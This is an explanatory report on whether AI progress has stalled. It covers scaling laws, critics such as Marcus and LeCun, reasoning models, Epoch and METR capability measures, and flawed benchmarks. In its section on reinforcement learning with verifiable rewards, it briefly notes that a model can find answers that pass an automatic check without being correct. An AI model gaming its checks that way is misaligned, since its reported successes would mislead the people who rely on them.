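# Has AI Progress Stalled, and Does It Depend on Breakthroughs Beyond Scaling?

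## What does the argument claim, and what does "scaling" mean?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2020 their developers have improved them in large part by building bigger models, training them on more text and spending more computing power on both, which the field calls scaling. Critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun among them, doubt that scaling can carry the field much further. The doubt comes in four versions, and public argument tends to run them together:

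- Stall claim: AI progress has stopped, or soon will.
- Methods claim: the gains that people credit to scale come from new methods, many of them unpublished, and not from scale alone.
- Training claim: models surpass people only at tasks for which developers specifically trained them.
- Architecture claim: further progress needs a network structure that nobody has yet invented.

A stall here means near-zero improvement on a stated measure over a stated period. If a test score rose by ten points last year and by five this year, progress has slowed but not stalled.

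The claim that AI progress has stalled is hard to reconcile with the claim that secret breakthroughs are driving it, because the second implies that progress is continuing. A critic can consistently hold both by saying that breakthroughs produced gains until some year and then ran out. That position needs evidence of when the gains ended, which proof that companies keep their methods secret does not provide.

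Fast progress is also compatible with the training claim. A company that builds practice material for law this year and for chemistry next year will sell a better system every year, but it will have to pay for the improvement on each task separately. Fast progress is compatible with the architecture claim too, because that claim is about a limit, and a system can improve quickly as it approaches a limit. There is some tension between the architecture claim and the methods claim, since the more the companies hide, the less an outsider can know about which architectures they have already invented.

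Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support another without further argument. A benchmark score that stays flat for a year supports the stall claim for that benchmark, and a model that solves familiar puzzles but fails unfamiliar ones supports the training claim. Neither result shows that a different architecture would do better, because showing that requires building one and comparing it with existing models.

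### How developers build a present system

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each list with information from the lists before it, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside these operations, and large models have many billions of them.

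Pretraining sets the values of the parameters. The training program runs the network over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. Developers track the result with the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured on text held back from training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven. The amount of computation is easy to estimate, because each training token requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

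A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. Developers partly close that gap with post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT and then packaged it for the public as ChatGPT.

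Human preference is an imprecise training target. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaced the learned model of human preference with a program that checks the answer. The language model writes attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Formally, training maximises the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, where v is the checker's reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised.

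The method works only on tasks where a program can check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with automatic tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. It also notes that a model can find answers that pass the check without being correct. The restriction to checkable tasks is much of what makes the training claim plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

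Developers can also use computing power after training, while the model answers. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and its scores in mathematics and coding rose. By early 2026 the practice had become widespread among developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The harness is the ordinary software around the finished model. It runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and stores notes for later steps. A better harness can raise a test score without changing any of the model's parameters.

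When a new release beats the old one, the gain may come from any of these stages, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which.

### The scaling laws

The case for scaling began with measurements of pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and fitted curves to the results. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the loss L fell as a power of compute C:

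L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by a little over 3%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Diminishing returns were part of the law from the start, so a developer who needs much more compute for the next improvement than for the last may still be making exactly the progress the law predicts.

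Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in transformers by a factor of 40, with only a slight effect on the loss. This result does not show how other architectures would perform.

Their formula has no floor, although they knew that it needed one, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models and fitted the form that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

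L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because its training text is finite. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. Even someone who knew everything about how people write could not be sure whether the next word would be "big" or "large". Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

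Training compute depends on the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, which they trained this way, outperformed a model four times its size that used the same compute.

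The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They traced the error to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974. Using ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss to 1.921, a drop of less than 3%. But the part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.157 to 0.104, a drop of a third. Both percentages describe the same improvement, so a writer can make it sound like a stall or a leap by choosing between them. The floor is also uncertain. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the part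 of Chinchilla's loss above the floor would be about 0.25 rather than 0.157. OpenAI concedes, in a post on the losses of its own models, that it does not know the floor for its data either.

These formulas are local fits to experiments, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, and no theorem guarantees that they hold beyond the tested range. They also describe only well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each scale. With four combinations they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive, but at small scale researchers have to do a lot of work on method before they have a smooth curve to extrapolate.

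### Why a smooth loss does not predict abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a given skill is irrelevant to most of them. A model can therefore learn to get the last digit of a sum right while the loss barely changes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do.

Wei and colleagues documented such changes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On six tasks from a large test collection, models trained with less than about 10^22 operations scored close to chance, and larger ones scored above it. Yet the smaller models' loss on those tasks had been falling all along, an improvement that the test scores did not show.

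Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, passes about 11% of the questions. At 95% per token it passes about 60%, so steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a sudden new ability.

The objection explains part of the effect. Du and colleagues tested it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by rescoring two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Performance still improved sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

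In practice, scaling laws have a mediocre record of forecasting performance on specific tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, stayed flat or got worse. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better measurement may resolve some of this unpredictability.

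Loss remains useful for comparing models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on the relation between pretraining loss and loss on other tasks. When the data is held fixed, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. Post-training and inference compute can then add abilities that loss doesn't reflect. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Neither a flat loss curve nor a falling one would therefore settle whether AI progress has stalled.

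### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), based on seventy years of AI research, that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. The lesson is about which methods to invent, and it does not support the idea that researchers can stop inventing them.

In the strict sense, "scaling alone" means pretraining with larger N and D while keeping the same architecture, kind of data and procedure. In this sense, the methods claim is true of present systems, because they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and trained chains of reasoning. The stall claim does not follow, since systems could keep improving by other means even if this kind of pretraining stopped giving useful returns. The architecture claim does not follow either, because a developer can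 keep the transformer and change the data or the post-training.

More loosely, "scaling" can mean using more compute of any kind, whether for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. The methods claim then becomes a question of how much progress came from new methods and how much from added compute. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had to be invented before anyone could put much compute into it, but that compute then produced part of the gains. Separating the two contributions requires measuring what the method gains at equal compute and what extra compute gains with the method unchanged. This meaning also makes the training claim harder to dismiss. Pretraining uses text of every sort, whereas reinforcement learning uses particular tasks whose results can be checked, so the larger reinforcement learning's share of the gains, the more it matters whether the skills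 carry over to other tasks.

The loosest meaning of scaling is more compute together with steadily improving methods. OpenAI describes its own progress this way, attributing a steep fall in its models' loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, though it does not say how much each contributed. Under this definition, the methods claim is not an objection to scaling, except for the part about secrecy, because defenders already count better methods as part of scaling. The architecture claim remains in dispute, since it concerns whether improvements to the present approach will be enough. A real stall would be the strongest evidence against this version of scaling, because abilities would have stopped rising while compute and methods both kept growing. Without a stall, the loose version is hard to test unless its defenders say in advance which inventions would count as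 more scaling and which as a break with it.

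## Who has said that progress was stalling, and what happened next?

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall", March 2022

Gary Marcus published an essay under this title when GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, was not quite two years old. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, such as transformers. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprints the two paragraphs he considers central. In the first, he argued that the scaling laws track the wrong quantity, since a model can get better at predicting words without gaining real comprehension. In the second, he argued that the laws are only observations and might fail one day, much as Moore's law (the long-running trend in chip production) had arguably begun to. His critics attacked the title, which predicts a halt, although neither paragraph does.

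Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, replied that neither AI nor cars with AI-powered driving assistance were hitting a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a researcher at DeepMind, declared that the game was over and everything now came down to scale. Marcus quotes de Freitas as a spokesman for pure scaling but leaves out most of the list that followed. That list included smarter memory and innovative data among the things still to work on, so even de Freitas was not proposing only to enlarge GPT-3.

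OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. The title was wrong within a year as a forecast of a stall, but the article's text has held up better. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed invented facts and faulty reasoning among the model's limitations, and the scaling laws are still fits to data, as Marcus said.

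### The reports about Orion, November 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar accounts of Google and Anthropic. The reporters relied on unnamed insiders, and nobody published a measurement that an outsider could check. If the reports were right, developers were gaining less than before from larger pretraining runs.

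Others quickly broadened the claim. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were hitting the same ceiling on capabilities. A story from the news agency AFP, which Hürriyet Daily News ran as *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, collected several different complaints. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI company Spellbook, thought some laboratories had relied too much on feeding in more language. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to hit a limit, and that people were probably now seeing this happen. Marcus called it a fantasy that continued scaling would turn language models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most or all intellectual work. Stevenson's complaint is about data, Luccioni's comes closest to saying that progress has stalled,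 and Marcus's is about whether scaling will lead to AGI, though a reader of the story could easily take all three as evidence of the same plateau.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also quotes him as saying, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He was recommending a different use of computing power, not predicting an end to progress.

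The defenders offered little evidence. Altman posted "There is no wall" and did not elaborate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that eyeballing the rate of improvement makes you think human-level AI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. This extrapolation assumes that improvement will continue at the same rate, which the Orion reports had put in doubt.

In December, the month of o1's full release, OpenAI announced its successor, o3. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1 briefly matched the top American model in February, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Sutskever had described a change of method that the industry was already making, and anyone who inferred a general stall from his remarks was wrong. CFG had argued at the time that the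 stages after pretraining still had room to grow, much as hybrid and electric cars reached the market while gains from the combustion engine were slowing. CFG also cautioned, as enthusiasts often did not, that the change made the future pace harder to predict.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, 2025

In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without a built-in chain of thought, and that GPT-5 would combine the company's ordinary and reasoning models. Marcus and Stanford's Natural Language Processing group both read the plan as an implicit admission that OpenAI could not reach GPT-5 purely by building larger clusters and gathering more data. Altman had published no scaling results, so they were inferring this from a product plan. The inference was reasonable, because if a larger pretrained model had been good enough to be called GPT-5, OpenAI would have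 had little reason to call Orion GPT-4.5.

Marcus also cited Grok 3 that month, for which Elon Musk's company xAI had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that it occasionally made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Marcus got it to describe a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the parts of a bicycle. Nobody had counted how often Grok 2 made the same mistakes, so these examples show that errors persisted but not whether the extra compute helped. The early scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that 15 times the compute cuts the loss by about 13%, and there is no reason to expect a cut of that size to eliminate fabrications.

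GPT-4.5 came out at the end of February. Altman warned that it was huge, expensive and unlikely to top the benchmarks, and OpenAI removed it from its developer API within five months. GPT-5 followed in August, after Altman had compared it to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users preferred the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored within days. Marcus called the new model overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

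This kind of disappointment comes from comparing a product with its advertising. OpenAI had also released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users already had much of the improvement over GPT-4 when GPT-5 came out. In the following months, there was little evidence of a plateau. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in spring 2026.

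### Sutskever's "age of research", November 2025

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do, needing many more examples and failing in ways that no one would expect from their test scores.

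Many listeners took this as another claim that AI progress had hit a wall. Sutskever then posted a correction, writing that scaling the current approach would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

A year later, Sutskever's claim about continued improvement has held. The other half of his claim is harder to judge, because a sceptic can cite any remaining failure as the missing thing and an optimist can cite any failure that has been fixed as proof that nothing was missing. Sutskever has a commercial interest in the answer, because Safe Superintelligence competes on research ideas against companies with far more computing power. Altman and Amodei have the opposite interest, because their companies raise money to build data centres.

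### Altman's bet and Marcus's list of converts

Altman himself has since bet that there is "another new architecture to find", one that would bring as large a gain as the transformer did over LSTMs. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) process text one token at a time, and researchers commonly used them for language before the transformer. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes the bet, with cuts, from a talk. Marcus places the talk fourteen months after Altman claimed to know how to build AGI, which dates it to about March 2026.

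The quotation is weaker than Marcus's headline. Altman bet that a much better architecture exists and advised using AI to help look for it, but the word "need" is Marcus's. Someone can expect a better architecture to be found while believing that the current one is enough to reach AGI. Marcus also puts Altman's earlier claim in quotation marks but changes the wording, though the meaning is close. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. Marcus has a point that the two statements are in some tension. If OpenAI already knew how to build AGI, a "mega breakthrough" would be less of a priority.

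Marcus goes on to list other insiders who he thinks have lost faith in pure scaling, and the list needs checking name by name.

Marcus's list includes LeCun as someone "no longer on board". LeCun mocked Marcus in March 2022, but three months later he published a long paper proposing a different design, built around a model that predicts how the world will change. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build his alternative. In 2022 he thought that deep learning was progressing but that language models were the wrong way to pursue it. He still thinks so, and he never held the view that Marcus says he abandoned.

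Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article published by IBM, presents Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as suggesting that relentless scaling could bring AGI within reach, but Marcus presents him as having abandoned the scaling camp. Hassabis said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He also guessed that one or two further breakthroughs would be necessary. Marcus is right that Hassabis doubts scaling will suffice, but Hassabis has not concluded that scaling has stopped producing gains.

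Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google are on the list for having "hinted at skepticism". Nadella said in late 2024 that the scaling laws are empirical observations and that some scepticism about them is healthy, and Marcus had written nearly the same thing in 2022. Marcus also reports that, in the same speech, Nadella named the computing power a model uses when answering as the next big thing. Pichai forecast a slowdown in December 2024, saying that the easy gains were gone and the hill ahead was steeper.

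Marcus also cites a delay to Meta's latest model and Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right". Both problems could have many causes, so neither is much evidence about scaling.

The leading defenders of scaling do not believe in pure scaling either. Amodei predicted in 2024 that companies would soon spend more compute on post-training than on pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep learning systems might be less than a decade from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. OpenAI planned to get there by combining new algorithms with much more computing power when models answer questions. Proof that pure scaling has failed would therefore do little to refute these defenders. They disagree with Sutskever and LeCun about how fundamental the new methods must be.

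### Slower than the forecasts

Ramez Naam made a more careful sceptical argument in late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI does much worse on real work than influential forecasts imply and that the gap is widening, though it does not say that progress has stalled. Naam disputes the time-horizon chart from the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and forecasts that extend it, such as the *AI 2027* scenario. He argues that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. He also argues that a gap should be expected because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work.

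OpenAI's own figures for the period still show a steep rise in its agents' success on research tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate on tasks of two to four hours at 23% in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself, and no outsider has repeated the measurement. If the figures are roughly right, success on these tasks at least doubled in seven months, even if Naam is correct that the forecasts predicted too much progress.

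### What 475 researchers thought

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

Brodsky reports the finding as a majority belief that deep learning alone is not enough and that AI must integrate structured reasoning and a grasp of cause and effect. That is a bigger claim than the one in the scaling question, because a respondent who expected ordinary neural networks to succeed with a better training method could also have answered "unlikely". Francesca Rossi, the former AAAI president whom Brodsky interviews, does favour combining neural networks with explicit rules, an approach that her employer, IBM, is developing.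 She points out that models which solve olympiad problems can still fail at simple arithmetic.

The survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was a mainstream opinion among the researchers who answered, and that Marcus was no longer an isolated critic. It isn't evidence of a stall, because the question was about where current approaches could eventually lead, not how fast AI was improving. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, when the first models trained that way were only months old. And the 475 people who chose to respond may differ from the many thousands who did not.

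### Two verdicts from Stanford

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's AI Index listed as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing". In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, reported that scaling was meeting its limits. Rival camps are unlikely to explain the difference, because Stanford HAI runs both projects, the AI Index grew out of AI100, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh sits on the Index's steering committee and the AI100 panel.

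The AI100 panel was judging a method, while the AI Index was reporting results, which can keep improving as the method changes. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits the scaling of compute and data with the main advances of the past five years. The panel finds that this approach is running into constraints on both, which shifts the frontier "toward reasoning and inference-time compute". *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase of progress.

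The panel evidently saw no conflict, since it also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented. It expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues. It also uses "scaling" narrowly, leaving out compute spent on inference.

Each verdict has a weak point. The AI Index claims that capability "is accelerating", and mainly cites SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. That rise shows improvement, but it would have to be compared with the rise in earlier years to show acceleration. OpenAI had also reported serious flaws in the test two months earlier. The other figures in the same paragraph, on how many firms and students use AI, measure adoption. The constraints AI100 describes had not yet stopped the growth of computing power, which Stanford HAI puts at about 3.3 times a year since 2022,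 though rising costs can slow that growth long before they end it.

### How the predictions fared

Some of the forecasts from these episodes are definite enough to score against the evidence of 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2025: hallucinations and absurd errors will survive the move to reasoning models | Correct so far. In Stanford HAI's spring report, the top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time. |
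| Marcus, 2025: merely adding data and training compute no longer brings the returns it did | Largely borne out. The AI100 panel reports a shift towards reasoning and inference compute. |
| Marcus, 2025: extra computing time will help in mathematics and coding but probably not in open-ended settings | Mixed. Agents went from 12% to about 66% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, but software can check those results too. |
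| Marcus, 2025: a major financial correction, "possibly soon" | Wrong for 2025, when corporate investment in AI rose 130%, by Lynch's figures. The AI100 panel does agree that AI "is not yet paying its way". |
| Luccioni, 2024: the "bigger is better" approach is reaching its limit | Partly right about the method, wrong if it meant that capabilities would stop rising. |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong. Leading models in 2026 still failed at tasks that people find easy. |
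| Amodei, 2024: the trend suggests human-level AI by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027. |

Marcus's predictions about which faults would last have been more accurate than his predictions of events. His February 2025 description of the industry as making "mild improvements" also looks inaccurate given the gains of the following year. The optimists have less of a record to judge, because Altman said there was "no wall" without giving a date or measure that could have shown him wrong.

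## Did capabilities stop improving in 2025 and 2026?

The broadest measures of AI capability kept rising in 2025 and 2026 for as long as they gave usable readings. Most serious critics accept that the measures rose but dispute what the rise means.

A single benchmark is a poor way to tell whether AI progress has stalled. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of a test within one to three years. After that, the score stays flat even if the models keep improving. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, have each built a measure that can outlast individual tests.

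### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI took the method, item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

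score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the results it has. It doesn't need results for every model on every benchmark, because it can compare two models through one benchmark they share and link models from different years through a chain of such overlaps.

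GPT-5 mini, for example, has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath. As models approach the maximum score on the competition, FrontierMath becomes the better test for distinguishing between them.

The formula determines only the differences between models' scores, so Epoch had to choose a zero point and a unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Combining every skill into one number is defensible only if models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and they mostly do. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and 0.68 for pairs from different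 fields.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached 167. The gain of 17 points in thirteen months works out to about 16 a year, compared with 14 a year in Epoch's fitted trend since September 2024. On this measure, progress neither stalled nor slowed. A one-point difference means little because Epoch re-estimates every score as results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the same model at 166.

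Lee's breakdown also shows that the gains are uneven across fields. Epoch can hold the benchmark difficulties fixed and re-estimate a model's capability using only one field's tests. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

Two later models now lead the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Epoch rates them as level, so the record passed to new models within eleven weeks. The gains reported by the companies themselves vary in size. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. IBTimes UK's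 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by only 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost, a saving that a chart of top scores would not show.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the index's frontier by company. Only OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's line was close to straight before and after its break. Nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, much of the fast pace of 2026 comes from a change that each company can make only once. The data for single companies is sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist admits, and the argument implies a steady pace rather than a stall.

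### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, counting length in human time. It has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

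The original suite had 170 tasks, which took people from a couple of seconds to eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks and moved the evaluations to new software. Most estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error after these changes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
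| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026, and a correction METR made in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut is small compared with the rise from one hour to at least sixteen in about a year.

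METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable estimates above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need both shorter and longer tasks. Once a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours.

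In June 2026, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. According to Hindustan Times, METR also tested Fable 5.2 before release, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that METR may skip some releases or measure them late. METR's chart therefore cannot settle whether progress slowed after spring 2026. The evidence for those months comes from the ECI and individual tests.

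Some forecasters who trust the chart still expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of the total. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

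### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about one in six problems in the whole test. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

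Leaked answers raise the score, and broken checks lower it. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown, but the broken checks would have kept a model that had never seen the answers from scoring much higher. OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. Epoch corrected the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems.

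Leaked test answers could in principle explain a rising trend as well as a high score, but only if the leaks got worse with every release, because a fixed amount of leakage would raise the scores of old and new models alike. Testers can check for this by writing new problems and keeping them private. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over three versions in September 2026, to stop models from benefiting from memorised answers. The company also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models already scored near the maximum.

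Over those few days Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 points to 53 and GPT-6 Astra's from 61 to 53, although neither model had changed. Anyone who compared scores across the versions would have seen an apparent collapse. The five-point gap between the two models also disappeared, so part of it evidently depended on which tests the company had chosen. The ECI is less exposed to this problem because it estimates how hard each test is, but it can't correct for a leak that affects most of its tests at once.

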